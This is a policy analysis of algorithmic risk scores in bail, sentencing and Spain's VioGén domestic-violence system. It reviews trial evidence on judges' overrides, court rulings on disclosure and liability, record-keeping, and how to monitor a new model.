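The judge's decision matched the PSA recommendation in about three cases out of four when the judge saw it (right-hand column), and in 70% of cases when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in eighteen. No such comparison exists for VioGén, so nobody knows how much of the 95% agreement would remain if officers formed their own view first.

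The interim analysis covers only one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out. In June 2026, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, published results from a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA. When it favoured release, they still imposed cash bail about 80% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 72% of the time after seeing it. (These shares are calculated from the published figures, which are percentages of all cases.)

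Overall, agreement in Utah rose from about 42% to 48%. The recommendation therefore raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places, although the judge in Dane County agreed with it far more often. The rate of agreement doesn't show whether officials are deferring to the score or ignoring it.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results from Dane County. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released without bail when the court had the PSA and 58% when it did not. But the PSA had no statistically significant effect on new crime, missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The rate of new crime was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it.

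Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself may have deterred very few people. They estimate that the choice between release and bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested, so even a much better score would have had little effect. If the PSA changed about 6% of decisions, it would have changed the outcome in roughly 3 cases in 1,000 (5% of 6%), unless those decisions happened to involve the people whom bail deters.

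Imai, Shin and colleagues conclude more generally that a risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, but the official needs to know whether an intervention would help. Bail may stop one defendant from reoffending but push another with the same score into more crime. VioGén has the same limitation. An officer can infer from a high risk level that a woman is in danger, but not whether a weekly call would protect her or whether she needs a place in a shelter.

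### Kentucky and Virginia

Judges in Kentucky already had a risk rating for each defendant when the state changed its bail policy in June 2011. The new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, the first of the policy, examined the combined effect of all its changes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

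Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the change, then compared cases on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high. After the change, judges decided not to require money about 50% more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of this increase may have come from the policy's requirement that judges consider the rating, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, although judges learned nothing new about them from the rating.

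The way an agency presents a score can change decisions even when the score stays the same. VioGén's risk levels work much like recommendations because each comes with compulsory measures, so renaming them could affect officers' decisions.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes a study by Stevenson and Doleac of risk scores in sentencing for serious crimes in Virginia. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear.

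A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence unjust, so leniency towards the young doesn't necessarily mean that judges disagreed with the prediction. An agency should not count such an override as a forecasting mistake. Use of the scores also declined over time, so a trial of only a few months could overstate a new model's long-term effect.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

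*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) finds that most judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it. The paper covers bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where defendants came before judges more or less at random. Judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

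A judge who releases more people will see more missed court dates and new arrests, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the rate of such misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

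The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm and reduced the racial gap in release. They seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more emphasis on drug use and ability to pay bail, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. The other judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

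The Dane County results seem to point the other way, but the two studies set the algorithm's cut-off differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. They tested the PSA with its own cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's, while Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge. A score can rank people better than most judges do and still have a badly placed cut-off. If officials mostly override a new model in one direction, the agency should check the cut-off before blaming the officials or the model.

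Officials can also notice software errors. Angelova and colleagues cite De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's study of a child maltreatment hotline, where call workers were more likely to override a recommendation if the software had calculated it incorrectly. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, even if most routine overrides don't help.

### Who gets the blame

Martínez Cristóbal argues that fear of blame leads officials to follow the software's result. An official who departs from it has to justify the decision in writing and risks personal blame if something goes wrong, whereas people blame the protocol if the official follows a result that turns out to be wrong. Over time, officials stop judging cases and only enter data.

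Evidence from bail courts supports part of this argument. Albright's results fit the idea that judges released more people because they could share the blame for a bad outcome. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon returned to their usual behaviour. Public pressure made them follow the algorithm more often, but their decisions were no better, since the rate of misconduct hardly changed.

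The argument about fear of blame fits VioGén less well. Martínez Cristóbal gives the example of an official who lowers an abuser's alert level shortly before he attacks again, but VioGén officers can only raise the level, and an officer who raises it is unlikely to be blamed for a later attack. If fear of blame were the main influence, officers should raise levels often. Extra paperwork and a heavy caseload are more likely reasons for an officer to leave a level unchanged when it seems too low.

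Ujué Agudo, who researches how AI influences human decisions, told the New York Times that such a system gets the credit when it works, but when it fails, people blame the human for not monitoring it properly. An agency could make this fairer by judging officers on what they knew and how much time they had. An officer who records a good reason for a decision that turns out to be wrong should not be punished, whether the officer raised the risk level or left it unchanged.

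### Checks on how officials use the model

Agudo suggests that people should state their own decision before they see the software's. This is the most useful check, because it distinguishes officers who agree with the software from those who defer to it. Officers could give a first opinion in a random tenth of Spain's roughly 44,000 new cases a year, since doing so in every case would take too long. That would provide more than 4,000 cases in which the ministry could count how often officers thought the software's risk level was too low, and how often they raised it. The ministry should collect these figures both before and after it introduces a learned model.

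The agency should also compare override rates across offices and groups for women with the same proposed level. VioGén may already underestimate the danger to foreign-born women. If officers raise levels less often for them than for women born in Spain, human oversight will widen the gap. Rates from small offices need caution, because an office with 100 cases and a true rate of 5% could easily record anything from 1 to 10 overrides by chance. An unusual rate is a reason to read the files. The agency should not set a target rate, since officers could meet it by raising levels at random.

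Recording officers' reasons for changing a risk level is worthwhile if it takes little effort. An officer could choose from a short list (a wrong answer on the form, a danger the form doesn't cover, a new event) and add one sentence. If officers have to write something only when they disagree with the software, they have an incentive to agree, so they should also explain a random sample of the levels they leave unchanged. If many officers give the same reason for raising a level, the agency may need to add a question to the form.

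Outcomes of overridden cases are harder to interpret, because women whose level an officer raises also get more protection. At a 5% override rate, Spain would have about 2,200 such women a year among new cases. If, despite the extra protection, they suffer more new violence than women who started at the same level and stayed there, officers are probably noticing real danger that the form misses. A lower rate of new violence would not settle whether they are. It would help to compare officers who often raise levels with colleagues at the same station who rarely do, provided cases reach them roughly at random.

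Finally, the agency has to check whether officers have time to assess each case themselves. An officer responsible for 100 women, all at low risk and reviewed every 60 days, would have about 600 reviews a year, or nearly three every working day, before taking any new complaints. The software could record how long each interview lasted and how soon the officer accepted the result. If officers regularly accept a level within seconds, the agency can't count their approval as an independent check on the model. It should reduce their caseload or send the riskiest disagreements to a specialist with time to read the file.

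## Disclosure, challenge and liability in court

A person affected by a risk score may know something the official in charge doesn't, such as that an answer on the form is wrong. To use that knowledge, they have to see the answers, find out whether the mistake changed the result, and persuade an agency or court to correct it. Courts in North America and Europe have ruled on how much an agency or software company must tell them, and a Spanish court has ordered the state to pay compensation for a poor assessment. Nearly all of these rulings concern tools already in use, but people will make the same demands when a learned model produces the score.

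### Loomis and the written warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The report also included a warning that such scores are not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence is, but the prosecutor still cited them. The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the "risk assessment tools". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

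In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to due process. He said that the formula's secrecy kept him from checking that the court had accurate information, that the score described a group rather than him as an individual, and that it improperly took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence.

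On accuracy, the justices noted that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis had the same report as the judge and could check those answers, but the justices accepted that he could not examine how the software turned them into a score. On the second argument, they held that a score could violate due process if it decided the sentence, but that this judge had relied on "other independent factors". On the third, they reasoned that counting sex makes the score more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

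The judge's other reasons were not fully independent of the COMPAS score. Two of them were Loomis's history and his record under supervision, and the answers in the COMPAS report covered arrests, returns to custody and new charges on probation. The judge may therefore have counted the same record twice, once directly and once through the score. Without the weights, nobody in court could tell how much of the score was based on information the judge already had.

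The ruling did set limits. A Wisconsin court may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community. As the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) explains, any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written notice of its limitations. The warnings about accuracy are that:

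- the company has kept the weights and the method of scoring secret;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the state must keep monitoring and re-norming the tool as populations change.

These warnings give a judge reason to be careful with a score of 8, but they don't show whether the right number is nearer 6 or 10. The defendant can't find out either. Brandon Garrett, a law professor whom Rudin and colleagues quote, points out that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. The second and fourth warnings are more useful, because they identify work that the state could do. But the ruling set no deadline for that work and allowed courts to use the score whether or not the state did it.

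Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* standard, under which a federal judge checks whether the scientific method behind expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did not consider this argument, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

Equivant welcomed the outcome, and its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* says the state can continue to use COMPAS to help judges with sentencing. Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, saying in his petition that the trial court had used the assessment "as a basis for incarcerating Mr. Loomis" (quoted in Chan, 2024, *Weaponization of Trade Secret Law*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

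### The argument over trade secrets

Rudin and colleagues reject the usual case for secrecy, which is that a company has a reason to invest in research if it can protect its work, and that COMPAS took years of such research. They reply that academics have been willing to build such models at no cost to the justice system and that short public formulas predict about as well, which would mean the public gains nothing from the secrecy.

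Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who replied for the company, wrote that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues responded that "the agency" does not include the person being scored. The judge in Wisconsin doesn't seem to have had that access either. A defense expert testified that the court did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

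Jackson and Mendoza also accused their critics of confusing secrecy with complexity. The two are different, since a company can keep a simple formula secret or publish a model too complicated to follow. But the distinction does little to justify the company's secrecy, because a simple formula would be easy to disclose. By 2020 the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, according to Rudin and colleagues. A patent would let defendants read the formula while stopping competitors from copying it, so it addresses the concern about protecting investment better than secrecy does.

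Secrecy does the clearest practical harm when someone enters a wrong answer. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after an error on his COMPAS form, which he noticed only after the decision. Although he could prove that the answer was wrong, he could not show that it had changed his score, and the refusal stood.

A successful challenge therefore has to show that an answer was wrong and that correcting it would change the result, and the second step requires the formula. On the five-question form invented earlier, anyone with the table of points can see whether correcting one answer would move a woman from high risk to medium. With COMPAS, most answers don't affect the violence score, so without the formula a prisoner who finds a mistake can't tell whether it made no difference or moved him up three bands.

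Publishing the formula doesn't prevent mistakes in the inputs. Rudin and colleagues also report a Californian case in which someone entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was. The scoring system was very simple, but no one caught the error in time. The court released the defendant, who murdered a bystander before his trial. A defendant won't complain about a score that is too low, so an agency has to search for such errors itself, for example by checking what was entered against court records.

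Secrecy makes that search harder for outsiders. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward County data who had long or serious records and the lowest possible score. One had a history of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. They argue that such scores should be impossible unless somebody entered or used the data wrongly. That may be too strong, since in the company's example a 51-year-old with several arrests for violence scores only 3. But because the formula is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a surprising score comes from a typing mistake or from the normal effect of age.

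### Flores v. Stanford

A group of New York prisoners got further with their challenge than Loomis had. In March 2018 the prisoners, who were serving sentences of up to life for crimes committed before they were 18, sued the members of the state parole board. The board must consider each prisoner's COMPAS scores and give an individual reason for departing from them. The prisoners argued that the tool sometimes counts youth against a person, while the constitution entitles people convicted as children to a real chance of release once they have matured. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. At 26 he had been refused parole three times and had a high score for violent felony risk.

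In February 2021 the federal court ordered Northpointe, which was not a party to the case, to hand over the data on its norm group and the regression models behind the general and violent scales. Only eight named lawyers were allowed to read the material, and they could not interpret it, so they asked to show it to Cynthia Rudin. Northpointe objected that letting such a prominent critic see its most valuable information would threaten its "very existence".

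In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected that objection. Documents already produced confirmed that age affects the score but did not show how much, so the models were central to the claim. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to keep the material confidential, and the court held that her low opinion of COMPAS was not evidence that she would break her word. If she did, the harm would be financial, which a court could usually remedy. Northpointe also argued that the formula hardly mattered because Delima was the only one of the eight named prisoners with a high score. The court replied that the weight given to youth is relevant to the constitutional claim regardless of each prisoner's total score.

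The difference from *Loomis* is probably due to the type of case. Parties to a civil lawsuit can demand relevant documents, and judges routinely protect trade secrets by restricting who reads them. Loomis was a criminal defendant asking for a new sentence, and the justices considered only whether he had a fair chance to respond to what the judge had seen.

The prisoners won only narrow disclosure. It took more than three years, they could not see the material themselves, and everyone who received it had to return or destroy it when the case ended. Other people with COMPAS scores learned nothing from it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* records that in February 2023 the court refused to let the case proceed as a class action for the time being and told both sides to discuss a settlement. They were in mediation that May, and the court had not ruled on whether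 the board's use of COMPAS was lawful.

A later American ruling could make audits harder to obtain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over hiring software, the plaintiffs asked for the company's bias tests. The law firm Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that the court refused, holding that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused a request for applicants' data because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' records. A public agency that wants its audit to count as evidence should commission it separately from legal advice and publish it. Its contract with a supplier should also settle who controls the test data.

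### Ewert and the duty to check

Loomis and the New York prisoners had to find the fault in COMPAS themselves. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put part of that burden on the prison service.

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown them to be accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The service argued that this duty covered facts in a prisoner's file but not test results. On 13 June 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada held that it covers both, and declared that the service had breached its duty. The service had known for years of doubts about the tools and had kept using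 them without checking whether the doubts were justified.

The court held that the service had breached the statute by failing to investigate whether the tools were inaccurate or biased. It did not find that they were, and Ewert did not have to prove the tools' effects to win this claim. His constitutional claims failed because he had not proved enough about those effects. The service had to do the research and, depending on the results, might have to change the tools or stop using them for Indigenous prisoners.

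No Spanish court has to follow this reasoning, but it would suit the dispute over foreign-born women in VioGén. Outside researchers found a worrying pattern but could not confirm it without the ministry's data. Under a duty like the Canadian one, the ministry would have to carry out the study after such a finding, without the researchers first having to prove discrimination. The duty would cover a new model as well as the old form, so an agency that already doubted how well its tool worked for a group could not switch models and wait for a complaint.

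### Explanations and source code in Europe

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have serious effects on a person. A bank refused a loan to an applicant who had a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave the applicant the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the restriction did not apply to it because the bank had made the decision.

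On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the party receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to. On 27 February 2025, in another credit-scoring case, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation, in terms they can understand, of the procedure actually applied to their data. A complicated formula alone would not be enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the material and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

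Neither ruling applies directly to VioGén, because police work comes under a separate EU directive with its own rule on automated decisions. If a Spanish court applied the same test to the police, it would have to decide how heavily officers rely on the proposed risk level. The 95% figure would not settle that, but a sample of cases in which officers recorded their own opinion first could give either side evidence.

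Spain's Supreme Court has gone further on access to software, in a case about BOSCO, the government program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a transparency organisation, found that BOSCO was refusing people entitled to the discount and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code, holding that citizens need to be able to check programs that decide their rights and that neither objection outweighed that need.

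The Interior Ministry keeps VioGén secret for similar reasons: to prevent hacking and to stop people from gaming the form. Gaming is a stronger reason for secrecy with VioGén than with BOSCO, which applies legal criteria that anyone can read. A violent man who knew VioGén's weights could coach a frightened woman on what to say. The ministry would still need to explain why that risk rules out confidential disclosure to an expert chosen by the other side, as in New York.

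An order to release a learned model's source code could also leave out most of the information needed to test it. The code for nearest centroid takes a few lines and is already in textbooks. One such model differs from another in the averages that training produced, which software usually keeps in a separate file. Someone who wants to test the model would have to ask for that file and for a description of the past cases used in training.

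### When the state has to pay

In September 2016 a woman reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, in Sanlúcar la Mayor near Seville, and asked for a protection order. Police rated her risk as "not appreciated", and a judge refused the order. The next month her husband stabbed her to death in the street in front of their two children. On 30 September 2020 Spain's National Court held the state liable. It awarded €180,000, with €70,000 for each child and €20,000 for each of her parents, according to The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020).

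The Spanish constitution entitles people to compensation for harm caused by public services, even when a service has worked normally. The family did not challenge the judge's refusal, which would have required a separate finding of judicial error, so their claim depended on the police assessment. The National Court accepted that the police rating does not bind a judge, but reasoned that judges use it as specialised information and that it also determines what protection the police themselves provide. Vicente Magro Servet, a Supreme Court judge, analyses the ruling in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (2021).

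The Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended rejecting the claim. The National Court agreed instead with a dissenting member of the Council, who listed the evidence the officers had or could have found. A doctor had recorded a bruise under the woman's eye and grazes on her neck. She said her husband had forced her to have sex, and an earlier complaint, later withdrawn, described threats with a knife. Nobody checked her account that he had tried to kill his first wife with his service weapon when he was a police officer in the Dominican Republic. Five days after her complaint, he burst into a council office while she was being interviewed there, and staff saw that she was terrified. The police were in contact with that office but did not revise the rating.

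The dissenting opinion also treats the killing as proof that the rating was wrong, which is its weakest argument. Even when ratings are perfectly calibrated, someone rated low risk will occasionally be murdered. If every such murder proved an error, every instrument would count as faulty. The evidence available before the killing is a much stronger basis for arguing that the rating was wrong.

Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, describes the award as compensation for a calculation error. Magro Servet, however, reports that the court found no fault in the calculation, and that the failure was in what the officers investigated and passed on. A more accurate model given the same answers might have produced the same rating.

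The court said in its ruling that the police had followed the protocol, but the dissenting opinion, which the court praised, found no trace of the forms the protocol requires. Four years after the complaint, a reader of the judgment can't tell which answers produced the rating or whether one more "yes" would have raised it.

Spain has paid more when a court was at fault. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia nº 1263/2018* (2018) awarded €600,000 to a mother whose former partner killed their daughter during an unsupervised visit that a court had allowed. The case did not involve VioGén.

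### What to keep for each case

These disputes show which questions people ask years after a decision, and so what an agency has to store when it makes one.

| Question in a later challenge | What the agency needs to have kept |
|---|---|
| Was an answer wrong? | Every answer, its source, who entered it and when, with corrections added beside the original |
| Would the right answer have changed the level? | The questions, weights, cut-offs and model in use that day, in a form that still runs |
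| Which instrument set the level? | The old score's level, the learned model's level, the mixing weight and the random draw |
| Did a person really decide? | The officer's own opinion, if recorded, and any change of level with the reason |
| What did the judge know? | A copy of the report sent to the court |
| When did the police learn of new danger? | Dated messages from other services and each later assessment |

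The random draw is easy to overlook. Suppose the ministry adopted the proposed blend with a mixing weight of 0.1. The old score rates a woman High, the learned model rates her No, and one of the two coins comes up heads, so the police treat her as Low. If she is attacked and a court has the software run again with a new draw, it will return High 81% of the time and Low 18% of the time. A High result would make it look as if the software had malfunctioned or an officer had ignored its rating. The agency should save the result of the original draw as well as the seed that generated it, because a later version of the software may turn the same seed into different numbers.

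An agency also needs to keep its old models. If it refits its model every year and overwrites the file, it can't reproduce last year's decisions. The amount to keep depends on the method. A nearest-centroid model with three classes and 250 inputs is little more than 750 numbers. A k-nearest-neighbours model consists of the past cases, so the agency would have to preserve the whole training set as it stood on the day of the decision. The old score also has to remain usable after the agency retires it, since people rated with it may still bring claims.

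Storing these records would cost little. With 35 answers per form and about 44,000 new cases a year, VioGén's first assessments would add roughly 1.5 million short entries annually, which would fit on a phone. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for this purpose, since the Spanish judgment came four years after the complaint. The agency should keep each record at least until the last date on which anyone could bring a claim, and longer if a case is pending.

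An agency's lawyers may object that these records would help the other side. If a woman is attacked after the learned model lowered her level, the file will show that the old score would have given her more protection. That would hurt the agency's case, but Spanish law can make the state pay even when the service worked normally, so keeping no records is a poor defence. Complete records might show that the officers asked the right questions and had good grounds for the level they chose.

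Detailed records also create a risk of unauthorised access. *Boletin Violencia de Genero* (2025), a bulletin from the Spanish judges' association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia, cites police officers' illegal access to VioGén as a sign of poor controls. The software should log everyone who opens a file, and someone outside the police unit should review those logs.

A VioGén file, unlike most COMPAS files, concerns two people with opposed interests. If a judge relies on the risk level when deciding whether to detain a man, the man needs a way to contest it. But many of the answers on the form come from the woman, and showing him what she said could provoke another attack. A court could let his lawyer see the answers about his record and conduct, withhold her address and safety plan, and have an independent expert rerun the model with any disputed answer changed. The expert could then report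 whether the risk level changed, without revealing the rest of the form.

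## Monitoring, revising and withdrawing a model

A model can get worse after launch without anyone changing it. Women may report different kinds of violence, officers may start to read a question differently, or a software update may break a calculation. An agency needs figures that would reveal such a change, and it should decide in advance how to respond. VioGén has run for almost two decades and has changed its forms several times, so its public statistics are a good test of how much an agency can learn from routine counts.

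### VioGén in 2026

On 31 October 2026 VioGén had 106,992 active cases, according to Interior Ministry figures in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026). Another 4,387 were in the supervised period that now comes before closure. The table compares the distribution with those on earlier dates. The August 2026 figures come from *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas* (Baena, 2026). The July figures, apparently from 2024, come from *Suben en España un 19% en un año las mujeres con seguimiento* (ALnavío).

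| Date | Low or below | Medium | High or extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | about 90% | 10% | 0.4% |
| End of 2020 | 90% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 31 July 2024 | not given | not given | 1.7% (1,588 cases) |
| 31 October 2025 | 85.0% | 14.1% | 1.0% (1,011) |
| 31 August 2026 | 83.5% | 15.3% | 1.1% (1,178) |
| 31 October 2026 | 83.7% | 15.3% | 1.0% (1,046) |

The number of active cases rose by 2,222 in the year to October 2026, and medium-risk cases accounted for 1,652 of that increase. Cases at the top two risk levels rose by only 35, which was smaller than their drop between August and October.

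Changing how cases are counted can make danger appear to rise or fall. Baena reports that the total of active and supervised cases was 5.0% higher in July 2026 than in July 2025, but 1.3% lower in August 2026 than in August 2025. Those percentages imply totals of about 104,200 for July 2025 and 112,600 for August 2025. A real increase of 8,400 cases in a month is unlikely, so the July comparison probably used a 2026 total that includes supervised cases and a 2025 total that left them out.

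The "special relevance" mark, which warns of very serious or lethal violence, has become more selective. In Navarre in February 2025, it covered more than half of all active cases, many of them at the lowest risk levels. Baena's national figures for August 2026 show 14,046 marked cases (13% of the total), all at medium risk or above. The rule or the way of counting has probably changed.

For each marked case, the software adds a note to the police file recommending that the court order a forensic assessment, as an official bulletin from Sistema VioGén explains. But in October 2026 the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist, according to *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026). The ministry should therefore count how many marked women get an assessment, and how soon, because a better model will not help them much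 if few are assessed.

### Does 1% mean missed danger?

On 9 October 2026 Madrid's regional government asked the central government, led by a rival party, for an urgent review of VioGén. According to Gacetín Madrid's *El Gobierno de Ayuso reclama al de Sánchez la "revisión urgente"* (2026), it argued that only 132 of the region's 12,851 active cases, or 1%, were at high or extreme risk, and that four of the eight women killed there in the past year had a low rating.

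The 1% is weak evidence of a fault. Madrid's share is almost the same as the national one, and the national share was lower in 2018 and 2020. El Mirón de Soria's *Castilla y León cerró agosto con 2.623 casos activos* reports that 5 of the 2,623 active cases in the region of Castilla y León were at high risk and none at extreme, apparently in August 2017. VioGén's original cut-offs reproduced the share of cases that experts had graded at each level, so they put few women in the top levels regardless of how well the form ranked them.

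A count of active cases also understates how many women pass through the high level. Suppose police take 1,000 new cases a week and keep each open for a year. If 5% start at high risk and drop to medium after three weeks, only 150 of the 52,000 active cases, or 0.3%, will be at high risk at any time. The ministry could remove this distortion by publishing the levels given at the first assessment.

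The four deaths aren't conclusive either. If Madrid's cases follow the national distribution, about 10,750 of them are low risk, and four deaths a year is a rate of one in 2,700. If the 132 women in the top two levels were ten times as likely to be killed, we would expect about 0.5 deaths a year among them, and none in most years. Most deaths would therefore be at the low level even if the form separated dangerous cases from others quite well.

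The national figures are a better reason for a review. Between July 2024 and October 2025, cases at high or extreme risk fell by 36%, while total active cases rose by 10%. The 2025 protocol took effect between those dates. Women who never needed the top levels may now be rated medium risk, or the new forms may miss danger that the old ones detected. The ministry could find out by scoring the same cases with both sets of forms.

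It could also test whether the cut-off for high risk is set wrongly. If the highest-scoring medium cases lead to serious violence about as often as high-risk cases do, the cut-off is probably too high. If serious violence is spread evenly across the medium and low levels, moving the cut-off won't help, and the form needs better questions. High-risk cases get extra protection, which complicates comparing them with medium cases, but analysts can at least compare the highest-scoring medium cases with other medium cases, because the women in both groups have medium-level protection.

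Moving the cut-off to double the share at the top would raise about 1,050 women from medium to high. If that meant weekly reviews instead of monthly ones, police would have to carry out about 42,000 more reviews a year. Ana Dávila, the Madrid minister for family affairs, said that Spain has about one officer for every 100 files.

Dávila also said the questionnaires had still not been updated. The central government has said the 2025 forms have more indicators, but Baena's report of September 2026 still describes a form with 35. Publishing the list of questions would settle this disagreement.

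### Too few deaths to steer by

Between 1 January and 23 November 2026, partners or former partners killed 47 women in Spain. In 34 of those cases there was no earlier report, according to AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026). Officially, a "report" includes a medical record of injuries or a police action that reached a court. VioGén therefore almost certainly had no case for most of the 34, and no change to its model could have protected those women.

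The other 13 deaths are the relevant ones for monitoring. Eight of those women had a restraining order in force, and in each case the man broke it. A judge had already seen enough danger to act, so stricter enforcement might have helped these eight women more than a more accurate score.

Thirteen is also a small number. If the underlying rate stayed the same, chance alone would produce anything from 6 to 20 such deaths in a year. A new model could raise the true rate by half without the annual total looking unusual. Regional totals are even less informative. Madrid had seven killings in 2026 by 25 November, three more than in all of 2025, according to Europa Press' *La Comunidad de Madrid llega al 25N con siete mujeres asesinadas* (2026). If those 11 killings fell at random between two equally dangerous years, a split of seven to four or wider would occur more than half the time.

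Death counts for the latest months may also be incomplete. InSpain.news' *Spain gender violence deaths* (2026) mentions a death in September 2025 that the government confirmed as a gender-violence killing only in January 2026. An agency that judged a new model by the deaths in its first three months could miss some of them.

Individual deaths can still reveal a bad rule. In December 2023 the interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, discussed 13 killings of women with VioGén files. In eight of them, the police had classed the case as inactive, so the woman had no protection. La Marea (2023) reported that he promised to revise the rules for closing cases. The 2025 protocol then added the supervised period. The fault was visible without a statistical test, and correcting it did not require a new score.

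### What a study of killings can teach

VioGén's next revision also draws on the most serious cases. In *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, Borraz reported on 3 December 2026 that the ministry was finishing a new protocol with new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. The government was by then a caretaker, so the next one will have to introduce the protocol. According to AIthropology Lab, the Crímina centre at Miguel Hernández University helps the ministry with validation.

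Reading such files is the best way to find a danger sign that the form doesn't ask about, or a message that never reached the officer in charge. Cases of attempted killing are especially useful because the woman can describe what happened in the days before.

Analysts can't tell from files on killings and attempted killings how common a risk factor is among women who come to no further harm. If they find two candidate factors in 60 such cases, they still have to check how often each occurs in ordinary cases.

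| | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|
| Killings and attempts with the factor | 45 of 60 (75%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Ordinary cases with the factor | 70% | 4% |
| Odds ratio | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Active cases it would flag | about 75,000 | about 4,300 |

Factor B is much more informative than factor A, although most of the 60 files don't contain it. Factor A appears in three quarters of the files, so someone who read only those would choose it, but it is nearly as common everywhere else. A form that gave it many points would raise the risk level of most women in Spain.

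A study of failures also leaves out the women whom police protected successfully. If men who threaten suicide already get close attention and therefore kill less often, suicide threats will appear in fewer of the files and look less dangerous than they are. Sixty cases also can't support many new weights. Kozhevnikova and colleagues' standard for complex models is more than 20 events for each input, so 60 cases would allow only two inputs.

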